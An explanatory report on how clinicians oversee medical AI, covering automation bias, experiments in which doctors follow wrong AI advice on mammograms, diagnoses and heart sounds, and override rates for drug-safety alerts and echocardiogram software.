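# Clinicians' roles in feedback to and oversight of medical AI

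## What does it mean for a clinician to oversee an AI system?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning (fitting a model to large numbers of past examples) to inform or carry out part of patient care. Hospitals and clinics use it to read scans, estimate which patients are about to get worse, write up consultations and suggest diagnoses. All clinical AI makes mistakes, and the usual safeguard is human oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Oversight here means watching an AI system's outputs or performance with the power to correct, restrict or stop it. In medicine, most overseers are clinicians, such as physicians, nurses and pharmacists, who look at the output and decide what to do with it.

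Overseeing an AI system is different work from what most clinicians trained for. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift from making decisions to reviewing them, in which providers accept, reject or revise a program's output instead of starting from scratch. This only works if they review the output well and consistently, and AHRQ warns that they do not always do so.

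### The main kinds of clinical AI

An image reader marks suspected abnormalities on a scan. One example is Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which a public clinic in Singapore began using in January 2025. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes how it lays a heat map over each chest X-ray and lists the abnormalities it has detected. Most authorised products are for imaging. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by the end of 2025, and radiology accounted for 77.5% of those from the last three years. As they point out, authorisation does not mean adoption, so the count is a poor guide to which devices hospitals use.

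A risk score is a probability calculated from a patient's record, often with an alert attached. A nurse might get a warning that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Note-writing tools include the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the record of it. Large language models (LLMs) are AI models trained on text that write answers, notes or summaries. Diagnostic language models are LLMs used for medical reasoning. Google's AMIE, for instance, interviews the patient and proposes a diagnosis. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reported on a 2025 talk in which the physician Adam Rodman said that AMIE was at least as accurate as the doctors in a blinded comparison using people acting as patients.

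Finally, some systems act without human approval. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for human oversight, works through automated insulin delivery, in which a sensor tracks glucose and a pump adjusts the dose.

Some of these tools are much easier for a person to check than others. A radiologist can compare a heat map with the image underneath it. A sepsis warning concerns something that may not have happened yet. A doctor has to check a drafted note against a conversation they may remember less well because they didn't write the note themselves. People retain what they write better than what they only read, an effect AHRQ raises about scribes in particular. An insulin pump may have delivered a dose before anyone looks at it.

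A detection tool's sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged. Makers can usually raise one by lowering the other, and the reviewer has to deal with the resulting errors. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) compared three programs with human first readers on health-screening films. All three had higher detection rates than the humans, but they also produced between 0.065 and 0.147 false detections per examination, against 0.002 for the humans. For every thousand films, a reviewer would have to check about 65 to 147 false marks from a program, compared with two from the human readers.

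### One chest X-ray, from the machine to the treatment

A chest X-ray starts with a radiographer, the technologist who positions the patient and takes the image. *Application of multi-scale feature extraction and explainable machine learning* cites research in which positioning problems caused 46% of image rejections, more than any other factor. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* shows why positioning matters with the case of an 85-year-old man whose X-ray was reported as normal, although the software marked a possible nodule behind the shoulder blade and ribs. He came back unwell six months later. On the new film the shoulder blade no longer covered the lung, and both the report and the software identified an abnormality. A radiographer who notices a shoulder blade across the lung, or an AI mark on top of a fold of clothing, can repeat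 the film or warn whoever reads it next, but someone else is responsible for changing the diagnosis.

At the Singapore clinic, a film that the AI classes as abnormal goes to a radiologist, who reports on it the same day. If the AI classes a film as normal, the patient's own doctor may look at it and act on it at once, and the radiologist's report follows by the next day.

Radiologists have more information than the software does. According to *Navigating the Spectrum* (2024), most chest X-ray tools use only the frontal image, whereas a radiologist can also check the side view. In that study, the AI alone produced 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists using AI did. If one of the extra findings is a false pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), a doctor could, in the worst case, put a tube into a healthy chest. The radiologist can dismiss the mark and report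 the film as it looks. A clinician's decision not to follow an AI output or alert is called an override.

The treating physician knows things that are not in the image, such as why the patient came in, and can order another test. In Singapore, a doctor who doubts a "normal" result can ask a radiologist to read the image early. *When the Diaphragm Deceives* (2026) describes an emergency department where no radiologist read the film. The AI flagged fluid beneath the lung, and the doctors confirmed the finding by ultrasound before relying on it.

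A much larger programme in Central and Eastern Europe also used further tests to check AI flags before treatment. Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports that 41 hospitals ran 494,688 routine chest X-rays through AI software. Radiologists reviewed the images, an outside panel reviewed the flagged ones again, and patients with suspicious findings had CT, biopsy or other tests. The programme selected 4,288 examinations for follow-up and found 209 new cancers, about one for every twenty selected. The technology chief of an AI vendor presented these results, and we cannot tell from the counts alone how many of the cancers a radiologist would have found unaided. The counts also leave out any cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed, because the programme followed up only suspicious examinations.

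A hospital committee can see patterns across many images, but it doesn't review each one. The most common worry is drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice after deployment that makes a model less accurate. A new X-ray machine could cause it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) tested a way of watching for drift at two NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals in England. Few images stood out as unusual, and those that did mostly had image-quality problems that staff such as radiographers could fix. Agreement between human and AI readings held steady at one site and rose over three months at the other. In live use, a committee would have to find out why agreement rose, because this can happen when readers learn from a good tool or when they stop checking it.

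If the pattern is bad, the committee can limit the tool to certain patients or suspend it. The committee may have many tools to monitor. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that their team at the Mayo Clinic has released 17 algorithms into its radiology practice since 2019.

### Three jobs under one name

People use "oversight" for at least three jobs that a clinician might do. The first is judging a single output, such as whether a mark on an image is a pneumothorax. The second is reporting a fault so that it reaches someone who can change the system. This kind of information is feedback, and it can be a rating, a correction or an incident report. The third is governance, which means deciding whether the hospital should use the system, for which patients, under what monitoring, and when to withdraw it.

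Overriding an AI system's output, reporting its errors and restricting its use protect different patients. A radiologist who overrides a false finding of pneumothorax protects one patient, but the software will probably make the same error on the next similar X-ray. Reporting the error might protect later patients, provided that somebody reads the report and can change the tool. Restricting the tool immediately protects everyone in the excluded group, but they also lose any benefit it gave them.

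Gaube and colleagues draw a similar division by layers. In the real-time layer, people correct individual outputs. In the systemic layer, they look for trends across many cases and can retrain the model, redesign the work around it or suspend it. In the compliance layer, regulators and compliance officers enforce law and contracts. These layers match the three jobs only loosely, because senior clinicians who restrict a tool sit in the systemic layer, while the power to withdraw its certification lies outside the hospital. Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight "does not arise incidentally". Someone has to assign it, train people for it and give them time, because a radiologist who is merely present oversees nothing beyond the image on the screen.

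### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, the K Health system interviews patients and prepares a summary with initial treatment recommendations, which a physician then reviews. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene.

Automated insulin delivery uses on-the-loop oversight, mostly by the patient. Gaube and colleagues describe users who check their glucose trend several times an hour and can give a manual dose, do a fingerstick test or turn the automation off. Clinicians review the accumulated data about once a quarter, when they can change the therapy settings but are months too late to correct any particular dose.

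In a talk reported by Penn LDI, Rodman argued that medicine should move from keeping clinicians "in the loop" to keeping them "on the loop". He said that approving every case is slow, scales badly and may erode clinicians' skills, and that in many studies a doctor with an AI did worse than the AI alone. He also thought that a hospital has to start with a human in the loop and move towards "on the loop" from there.

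Case-by-case review also produces a record of disagreements, which hospitals use to find errors. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers what would happen if software in the UK reported normal films with no radiologist involved. Hospitals would lose their usual audits of discrepancies between readers and would need a substitute, such as having radiologists report a random sample of the films that the AI passed as normal.

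The Singapore clinic does not fit neatly under either label. A doctor can act on a film that the AI has sorted as "normal" before a radiologist sees it, but a radiologist still reports every film by the next day.

### Automation bias

A person in either position may still not check the AI's output carefully. Automation bias, an idea that comes from aviation, is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough scrutiny. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly automated aircraft and, in *Automation Bias*, described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can lead to commission errors, which are acting on a wrong output, such as treating a pneumothorax that isn't there. It can also lead to omission errors, which are missing something because the system failed to flag it, such as sending home a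 patient with a nodule because the system reported the film as normal.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates worked at a simple flight simulator. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions, and the other half had only their gauges and map. The students with the aid knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

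Even so, the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided group. So a tool can improve average performance and still cause errors that nobody would have made without it. Skitka also tried adding a second crew member, but this reduced neither kind of error.

Professional pilots, who might be less careless than students, also erred in another simulation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had five other indicators to check. They said afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

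Both forms of automation bias occur in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) found that correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. Participants acted on false alerts, and they missed more errors when the software gave no alert than when they had no software.

A clinician can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct output, as a reader might have dismissed the mark behind the 85-year-old's shoulder blade. The aim is therefore appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A hospital that counts overrides learns very little about whether reliance is appropriate unless it also finds out whether the clinician or the AI was correct.

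### What a successful overseer must be able to do

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a person needs four things to oversee a system effectively: the causal power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. In practice, a clinician who already has that intention must detect the error, know the better answer, have the time and authority to act, and have the action take effect. An error gets through if any one of these fails, so a reviewer who managed each of the four nine times in ten, independently, would still let through about a third of the errors (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

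According to Gaube and colleagues, detecting an AI system's error requires a cue that is available, noticeable and correctly understood. A false mark on an X-ray provides a cue, but when a sepsis alert fails to fire, there is none, and the nurse has to recognize the problem from the patient's condition. Errors are also harder to detect when a system rarely fails, because people watch it less closely.

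A clinician can suspect that an AI's answer is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a doctor may distrust a "normal" reading of an X-ray but need a CT scan to identify the problem. The clinician may also be less accurate than the AI. In the Cedars-Sinai study that Penn LDI cites, raters judged 77% of the AI's treatment recommendations optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians' decisions. Sterz and colleagues call it ironic that hospitals adopt such systems to overcome human imperfections and then appoint the same humans to supervise them. A less accurate clinician can still catch some kinds of errors that the AI makes, but a clinician's disagreement is, by itself, weak evidence that the AI was wrong.

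Clinicians' time and authority to oversee an AI system depend mostly on their employer. Radiologists may have full authority to override the system but a queue that leaves them no time to do so, and Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight also fails when monitoring is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, however conscientious they are.

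The overseer's action also has to change something. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button or objections that nobody in the workplace considers. A correction can also come too late. On the Singapore pathway, a radiologist may correct a false "normal" the next day, after the doctor has already acted on it, and the correction helps only if someone calls the patient back.

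## How often do clinicians accept AI advice that is wrong?

In experiments where researchers gave clinicians wrong AI advice, the clinicians answered wrongly in from about 10% to 80% of cases, depending on who they were, how large the error was and how hard it was to check. Clinicians also get some cases wrong without AI, so an experiment that doesn't measure their unaided accuracy can overstate how many errors the advice caused.

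### Radiologists with a simulated AI

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

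| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, and experience made a difference only when it was wrong. The very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years of practice on average, still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiology society that published the study. Dratsch said in the release that this had surprised the team. The inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a real clinic could mean unnecessary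 tests.

These effects are very large, but it is hard to tell from them how often the radiologists accepted wrong advice. Every reading came with a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 mammograms each radiologist would have misjudged without one. A radiologist could also reject the suggested category and pick a different wrong one. A wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since some neighbouring categories lead to much the same care.

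### Errors planted in a language model's advice

A BI-RADS suggestion is only a category, but a language model can give reasons, and a doctor might notice that the reasons are bad. Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors do notice in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, later published in *NEJM AI* as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were unusually well prepared, as all of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

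Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients). They could use their usual resources and could consult or ignore recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. The trial's registration, listed on MedPath as *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

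Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The leading diagnosis was worth up to 18 points and each other item, such as a supporting finding or a sensible next test, was worth much less, so the score depends heavily on that diagnosis. Physicians who had the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group, a difference of 18.3 percentage points after adjustment.

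These averages include three vignettes on which both groups had sound advice, so scores on the flawed vignettes probably fell further than the averages did. If the planted errors didn't affect scores on those three, scores on the flawed ones fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the ChatGPT advice, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, an NEJM Clinician summary for doctors.

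Planted errors still misled some physicians in the trial after 20 hours of AI training. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, but the trial included none, so it can't show whether the training helped.

### Would any wrong information do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any inaccurate information would mislead physicians in this way. A colleague's wrong opinion or a mistake in a textbook may also lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias.

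We can't tell from Qazi's trial whether physicians gave wrong advice extra credit because it came from a machine. In the plan registered in the AEA RCT Registry as *Trust or Verify?* (2025), both groups have access to ChatGPT-4o, and the only difference between them is whether the advice contains deliberate errors. The trial therefore compares wrong advice with right advice, which is useful for measuring how much damage the wrong advice did.

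To test whether physicians defer to AI in particular, researchers would need a third group who read the same flawed text but believe that a human specialist wrote it. If physicians followed the text more often when they thought it came from an AI, the difference would be deference to AI. A fourth group given no advice would show how many of the vignettes physicians get wrong on their own, and so whether flawed advice is worse than none.

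In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by humans, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate whichever source the label named, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but the experiment predates ChatGPT, and doctors who now use language models every day might react differently to an AI label.

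Whether clinicians would have accepted the same wrong advice from a colleague affects what a hospital should do, though it makes no difference to the misdiagnosed patient. If clinicians trust machines too much, teaching them about the failings of AI might help, but if they trust any plausible advice, it makes more sense to reduce the number of errors or make them easier to detect.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether wrong AI output is worse than none. Ten readers from England's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool from Lunit. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. So the readers missed cancers they had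 been able to find unaided, because (or at least when) the software hadn't flagged them. These are omission errors, like those of Skitka's students.

Eye-tracking data fit this account. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second than when they read without the AI (0.44 against 0.47).

False alarms had the opposite effect. On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it, so they wrongly flagged fewer healthy women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding unaided, but only two did with the AI. The software had put three false marks on that image, with suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Perhaps the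 low scores reassured readers. The study was a pilot, and all the readers did the unaided round first, so the order may explain some of the change.

### A wrong suggestion during a consultation

All these participants were looking at a finished image or description. In a real consultation, the doctor is still asking questions when the AI makes a suggestion, so they can test it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tried to reproduce this. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, played by a voice model that answered questions and supplied examination findings on request. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, it still produced suggestions, but the doctor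 never saw them.

The researchers picked difficult cases but planted no errors, and the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in more than a third of the cases. When doctors could see a wrong suggestion, their own first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%).

Most of this apparent acceptance was agreement that would probably have happened anyway. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, the doctors' first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). Patients who mislead the software often mislead the doctor in the same direction. The match rate was about 17 percentage points higher when doctors saw the suggestion, and only this difference could be due to seeing it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −2.7 to 36.8 points, so the experiment is compatible with no effect and with a very large one.

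The doctors with the assistant were more likely to include the correct diagnosis among their top three, so the assistant helped overall on these cases despite the errors. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

The hidden-suggestion condition is a good idea, and it changes how to interpret the other experiments. Counting how often doctors agree with an AI's natural mistakes gives too high a figure, because those mistakes cluster in difficult cases. Planted errors partly avoid this problem because researchers can put them in easy cases too, but they may not resemble the mistakes an AI really makes.

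### A system that gets worse while people use it

A clinician who fails to spot one wrong output might still notice that a system has begun to fail often. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026). They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents (doctors still in supervised training) and 11 were experienced doctors.

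Participants listened to 40 recordings and classified each one as normal or abnormal. They saw two visualisations of the sound and could replay it as often as they liked. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last.

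Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants agreed with it in about 42% of cases.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer, so their first answers show how accurate they were without the AI. This baseline did not change significantly across the four blocks. From the second block on, participants' final answers were less accurate than the baseline but still more accurate than the AI, so they did resist many of its errors. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants who had its advice were right 81% of the time, so they must have rejected some correct recommendations.

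Cognitive forcing means making a clinician record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to protect people from wrong advice, but participants who answered first did only about as well overall as those who saw the AI's recommendation first. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. Their unaided answers had not got worse, so they must have changed a correct answer in a good number of cases.

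Participants also seem to have lost confidence in their own judgment before they lost trust in the AI. They rated their confidence in each answer and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the system. In the group that answered first, confidence in the unaided answers dropped by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Trust in the AI did not drop comparably until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to blame their own hearing when they disagreed with the AI.

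After the experiment, six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. The other 30 reported no change, although they had just worked through ten wrong recommendations in a row. Nobody told the participants the correct answers during the experiment, and clinicians at work often don't learn them either, or learn them months later.

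In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with visualisations from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had broken down. Schlicker and colleagues accept that they can't say for certain whether the mismatch or the wrong recommendations contributed more to the results in that block. The mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because participants who answered first heard and saw the same mismatched material, and their unaided accuracy held up. But that group had only 24 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

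A real fault might also be harder to notice, because reliability could drift slowly over a year rather than collapse within 40 recordings, as it did in this experiment. On the other hand, a clinician would know more about the patient than their age group, their sex and where someone held the stethoscope.

### Who is most easily misled?

Training in the clinical task seems to protect people from wrong AI advice more reliably than training in AI does, but the studies disagree about how much. The most encouraging result comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents in Turkey read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. Among residents in their first three years, accuracy fell from 77.3% when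 the estimate was right to 45.3% when it was wrong. Among those in their fourth and fifth years, accuracy was nearly the same (90.7% and 89.3%). When the patient had cancer and the AI estimate was too low, the junior residents chose the right management only 48% of the time.

The senior residents could apparently tell that the wrong estimates were wrong. Their median confidence in those estimates was 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 for the junior residents. But the errors were large, with the wrong estimates differing from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. The residents were also reading a written description of the findings, so they didn't have to detect anything in an image. Someone who knows that the described features mean cancer will not trust a low risk score.

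Experienced clinicians also accept smaller AI errors on real images. In an experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, Filippo Pesapane's team altered 30% of an AI's recommendations on 200 mammograms by a single category without telling the six radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the AI's advice came first, readers followed the altered recommendations 36.1% of the time. The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced pair and 30.0% for the most experienced, but with two readers in each group, the ranking could easily be due to chance. When radiologists read the image before seeing the advice, they still changed their answer towards the wrong recommendation in 33.9% of cases, so reading first again made little difference.

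Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, and Taib's readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, lost nearly half their sensitivity on cancers that the AI missed. The pattern fits the idea that expertise helps when the error contradicts something the clinician knows well. It helps less when the case is borderline or when the AI flags nothing for the clinician to dispute.

The evidence on whether time pressure makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong AI advice is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, found that participants moved further towards the AI's answer when they were short of time. This made the harm from wrong advice greater than time pressure alone would explain. But time pressure worsened participants' performance less when they had the AI than when they worked without it. People in a hurry may therefore gain more from an AI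 that is usually right, but lose more each time it is wrong.

How hard an error is to check may matter more than experience or speed. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians, nearly all past residency, answered 16 questions each. They then saw the system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could revise their own answer. The errors in the study were ones the system made itself.

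In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%) and gave it up in the other 17. They kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the physicians' ratings may partly follow from their conclusions. A doctor who already finds an answer convincing is more likely to read an ambiguous source as supporting it, even though Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge the two separately. Still, the physicians looked at the evidence and changed their minds when it seemed good, as careful reviewers should. The same habit helped them on questions they had first got wrong, where they adopted the system's correct answer 76.9% of the time when a source seemed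 to support it and 34% when none did. A wrong answer with a plausible citation passes this kind of check, and the physician would have to know the subject well, or read further, to find the error.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

The experiments behind these percentages contain far more AI errors than a deployed system would produce, because researchers can't study how clinicians respond to errors that almost never happen. The percentages therefore don't show how often working clinicians accept errors. Suppose that 6 in every 1,000 women screened have a detectable cancer and that the software misses one in ten of these. A reader would then see such a cancer about once in 1,700 mammograms, whereas Taib's readers saw 14 in a set of 60. If sensitivity on those cancers fell from 71% to 39%, as it did in that study, readers would miss roughly one extra cancer for every 5,000 women screened,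 before counting any that the software helped to find.

The true figure could be higher or lower. A reader who hasn't seen an error for months may be less watchful, and easier to mislead, than one who sees several in an afternoon. Most of these experiments lasted a session or two, which is too short for that kind of trust to build up, or to show whether clinicians learn a tool's weaknesses and get better at catching its errors.

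Laboratory participants have less at stake, since no patient gets hurt if they are careless. A doctor who is unsure about a real patient can also examine them again, order another test, ask a colleague or wait a day, and a later step in the patient's care may catch an error. In a vignette study, the first answer is usually final. But interruptions and fatigue make careful checking harder in the clinic, and most experiments leave these out.

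*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review that covers both the Dratsch and the Qazi studies, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The review also describes a trial with real patients, the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. The radiologists may well have missed some cancers because the AI did, but if so, they found more extra cancers with its help than they missed because of it.

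MASAI does not report how often clinicians accepted wrong AI advice, and this would be difficult to measure in any working hospital. It would require knowing which of the AI's outputs were wrong and what the clinician would have decided without them. If the software and the radiologist both passed a film as normal, the hospital's records would show the same agreement whether the patient was healthy or had a cancer that the radiologist would have found alone.

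## When clinicians overrule AI, do decisions get better?

Overruling an AI system improves decisions only if clinicians correct more errors than they introduce. That is easy when the system is often wrong. When it is right 95% of the time, clinicians have so few errors to correct that overriding even a small share of its right answers can cancel out the benefit.

### Drug-safety alerts

Doctors were overruling software long before modern AI, and the longest record of this comes from drug-safety alerts. Prescribing software shows these alerts when, for example, a doctor orders two drugs that interact or a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. Much of this software uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the doctor still has to decide whether to follow each alert.

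Decisions usually don't get better when clinicians overrule AI. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where prescribers overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.

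Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, judge whether an override was appropriate by reading the patient's chart and comparing the prescriber's stated reason with criteria based on guidelines. The most common reasons are that the doctor will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. In the studies that Poly and colleagues examined, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

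A range that wide suggests that the studies differed in their criteria as well as in their doctors. In two studies of outpatient practices from 2009 to 2011, reviewers classed 12% and 68.2% of drug-interaction overrides as appropriate. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, but they were applying the same written criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria were right. Harm to patients would be a better test, but only five of the 23 studies looked at it. Poly and colleagues list an increase in harm from inappropriate overrides in all five.

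### What a high override rate means

A 90% override rate may reflect poor alerts rather than careless doctors. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse et al., 2025), pharmacists checked 647 alerts at a German university hospital, nearly all of which the software had classed as severe. They judged 535 correct in content, but only 105 of those relevant to the patient. For example, the software correctly warned that taking candesartan and spironolactone together can raise potassium to dangerous levels, but the pharmacists counted that alert as irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal.

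A perfectly careful doctor would therefore have overridden about 84% of these alerts. A doctor who overrode all 647 without reading them would have been right about 84% of the time, but would have missed all 105 that mattered. Both doctors would have a high override rate and a high share of appropriate overrides, so a hospital would have to look at how they responded to those 105 alerts to tell them apart.

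*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at the 62 providers with the highest override rates at a group of US primary care practices and reviewed eight drug-interaction overrides from each. Even in this group, 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk, most often of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts get clinicians into the habit of overriding, so they dismiss true alerts too. If that is right, a hospital that removes useless alerts might improve clinicians' decisions on the rest without retraining anybody.

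A high override rate sometimes has little to do with the alert's content or how careful the user is. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital. The reminder also fired when an outpatient provider opened the record, though that provider had no reason to act on it.

The patient's history also matters. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about a class of common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts. The override rate was 52% in family and internal medicine, 14% for inpatients and 4% in emergency care. Of the 882 overrides, 845 were for patients who had taken such a painkiller before. When patients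 had not, clinicians overrode only 37 of 949 alerts, about 4%. They probably reasoned that patients with earlier use had tolerated the drug. Family doctors see more patients on long-standing prescriptions, which may explain their higher override rate. The reasoning could still be wrong, because a patient who took a painkiller for a week without trouble may be harmed by taking it for a year.

Override rates also leave out problems that the software failed to flag. The pharmacists in Bauer's study made 244 interventions on the wards, and 158 of those concerned problems that had triggered no alert.

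### Disagreement over heart scans

AI proper interrupts clinicians less often than a prescribing system does, and its errors are harder to check against a guideline. The PROTEUS trial tested one AI product, EchoGo Pro, on patients in the UK. The software analyses stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound films of the heart at rest and under exertion, and reports whether the patient is at high or low risk of severe coronary artery disease. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) compared its reports with the clinicians' own readings for 854 patients.

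The reported agreement rate was 60%, but this counts the 222 scans that the software rejected for poor image quality as non-agreement. Where both the software and the clinician gave a definite answer, they agreed on 512 of 625 scans, or 82%. Clinicians disagreed with a larger share of the software's high-risk ratings than of its low-risk ones. They read 36 of the 74 high-risk patients as negative (almost half) and 77 of the 558 low-risk patients as positive (about 14%).

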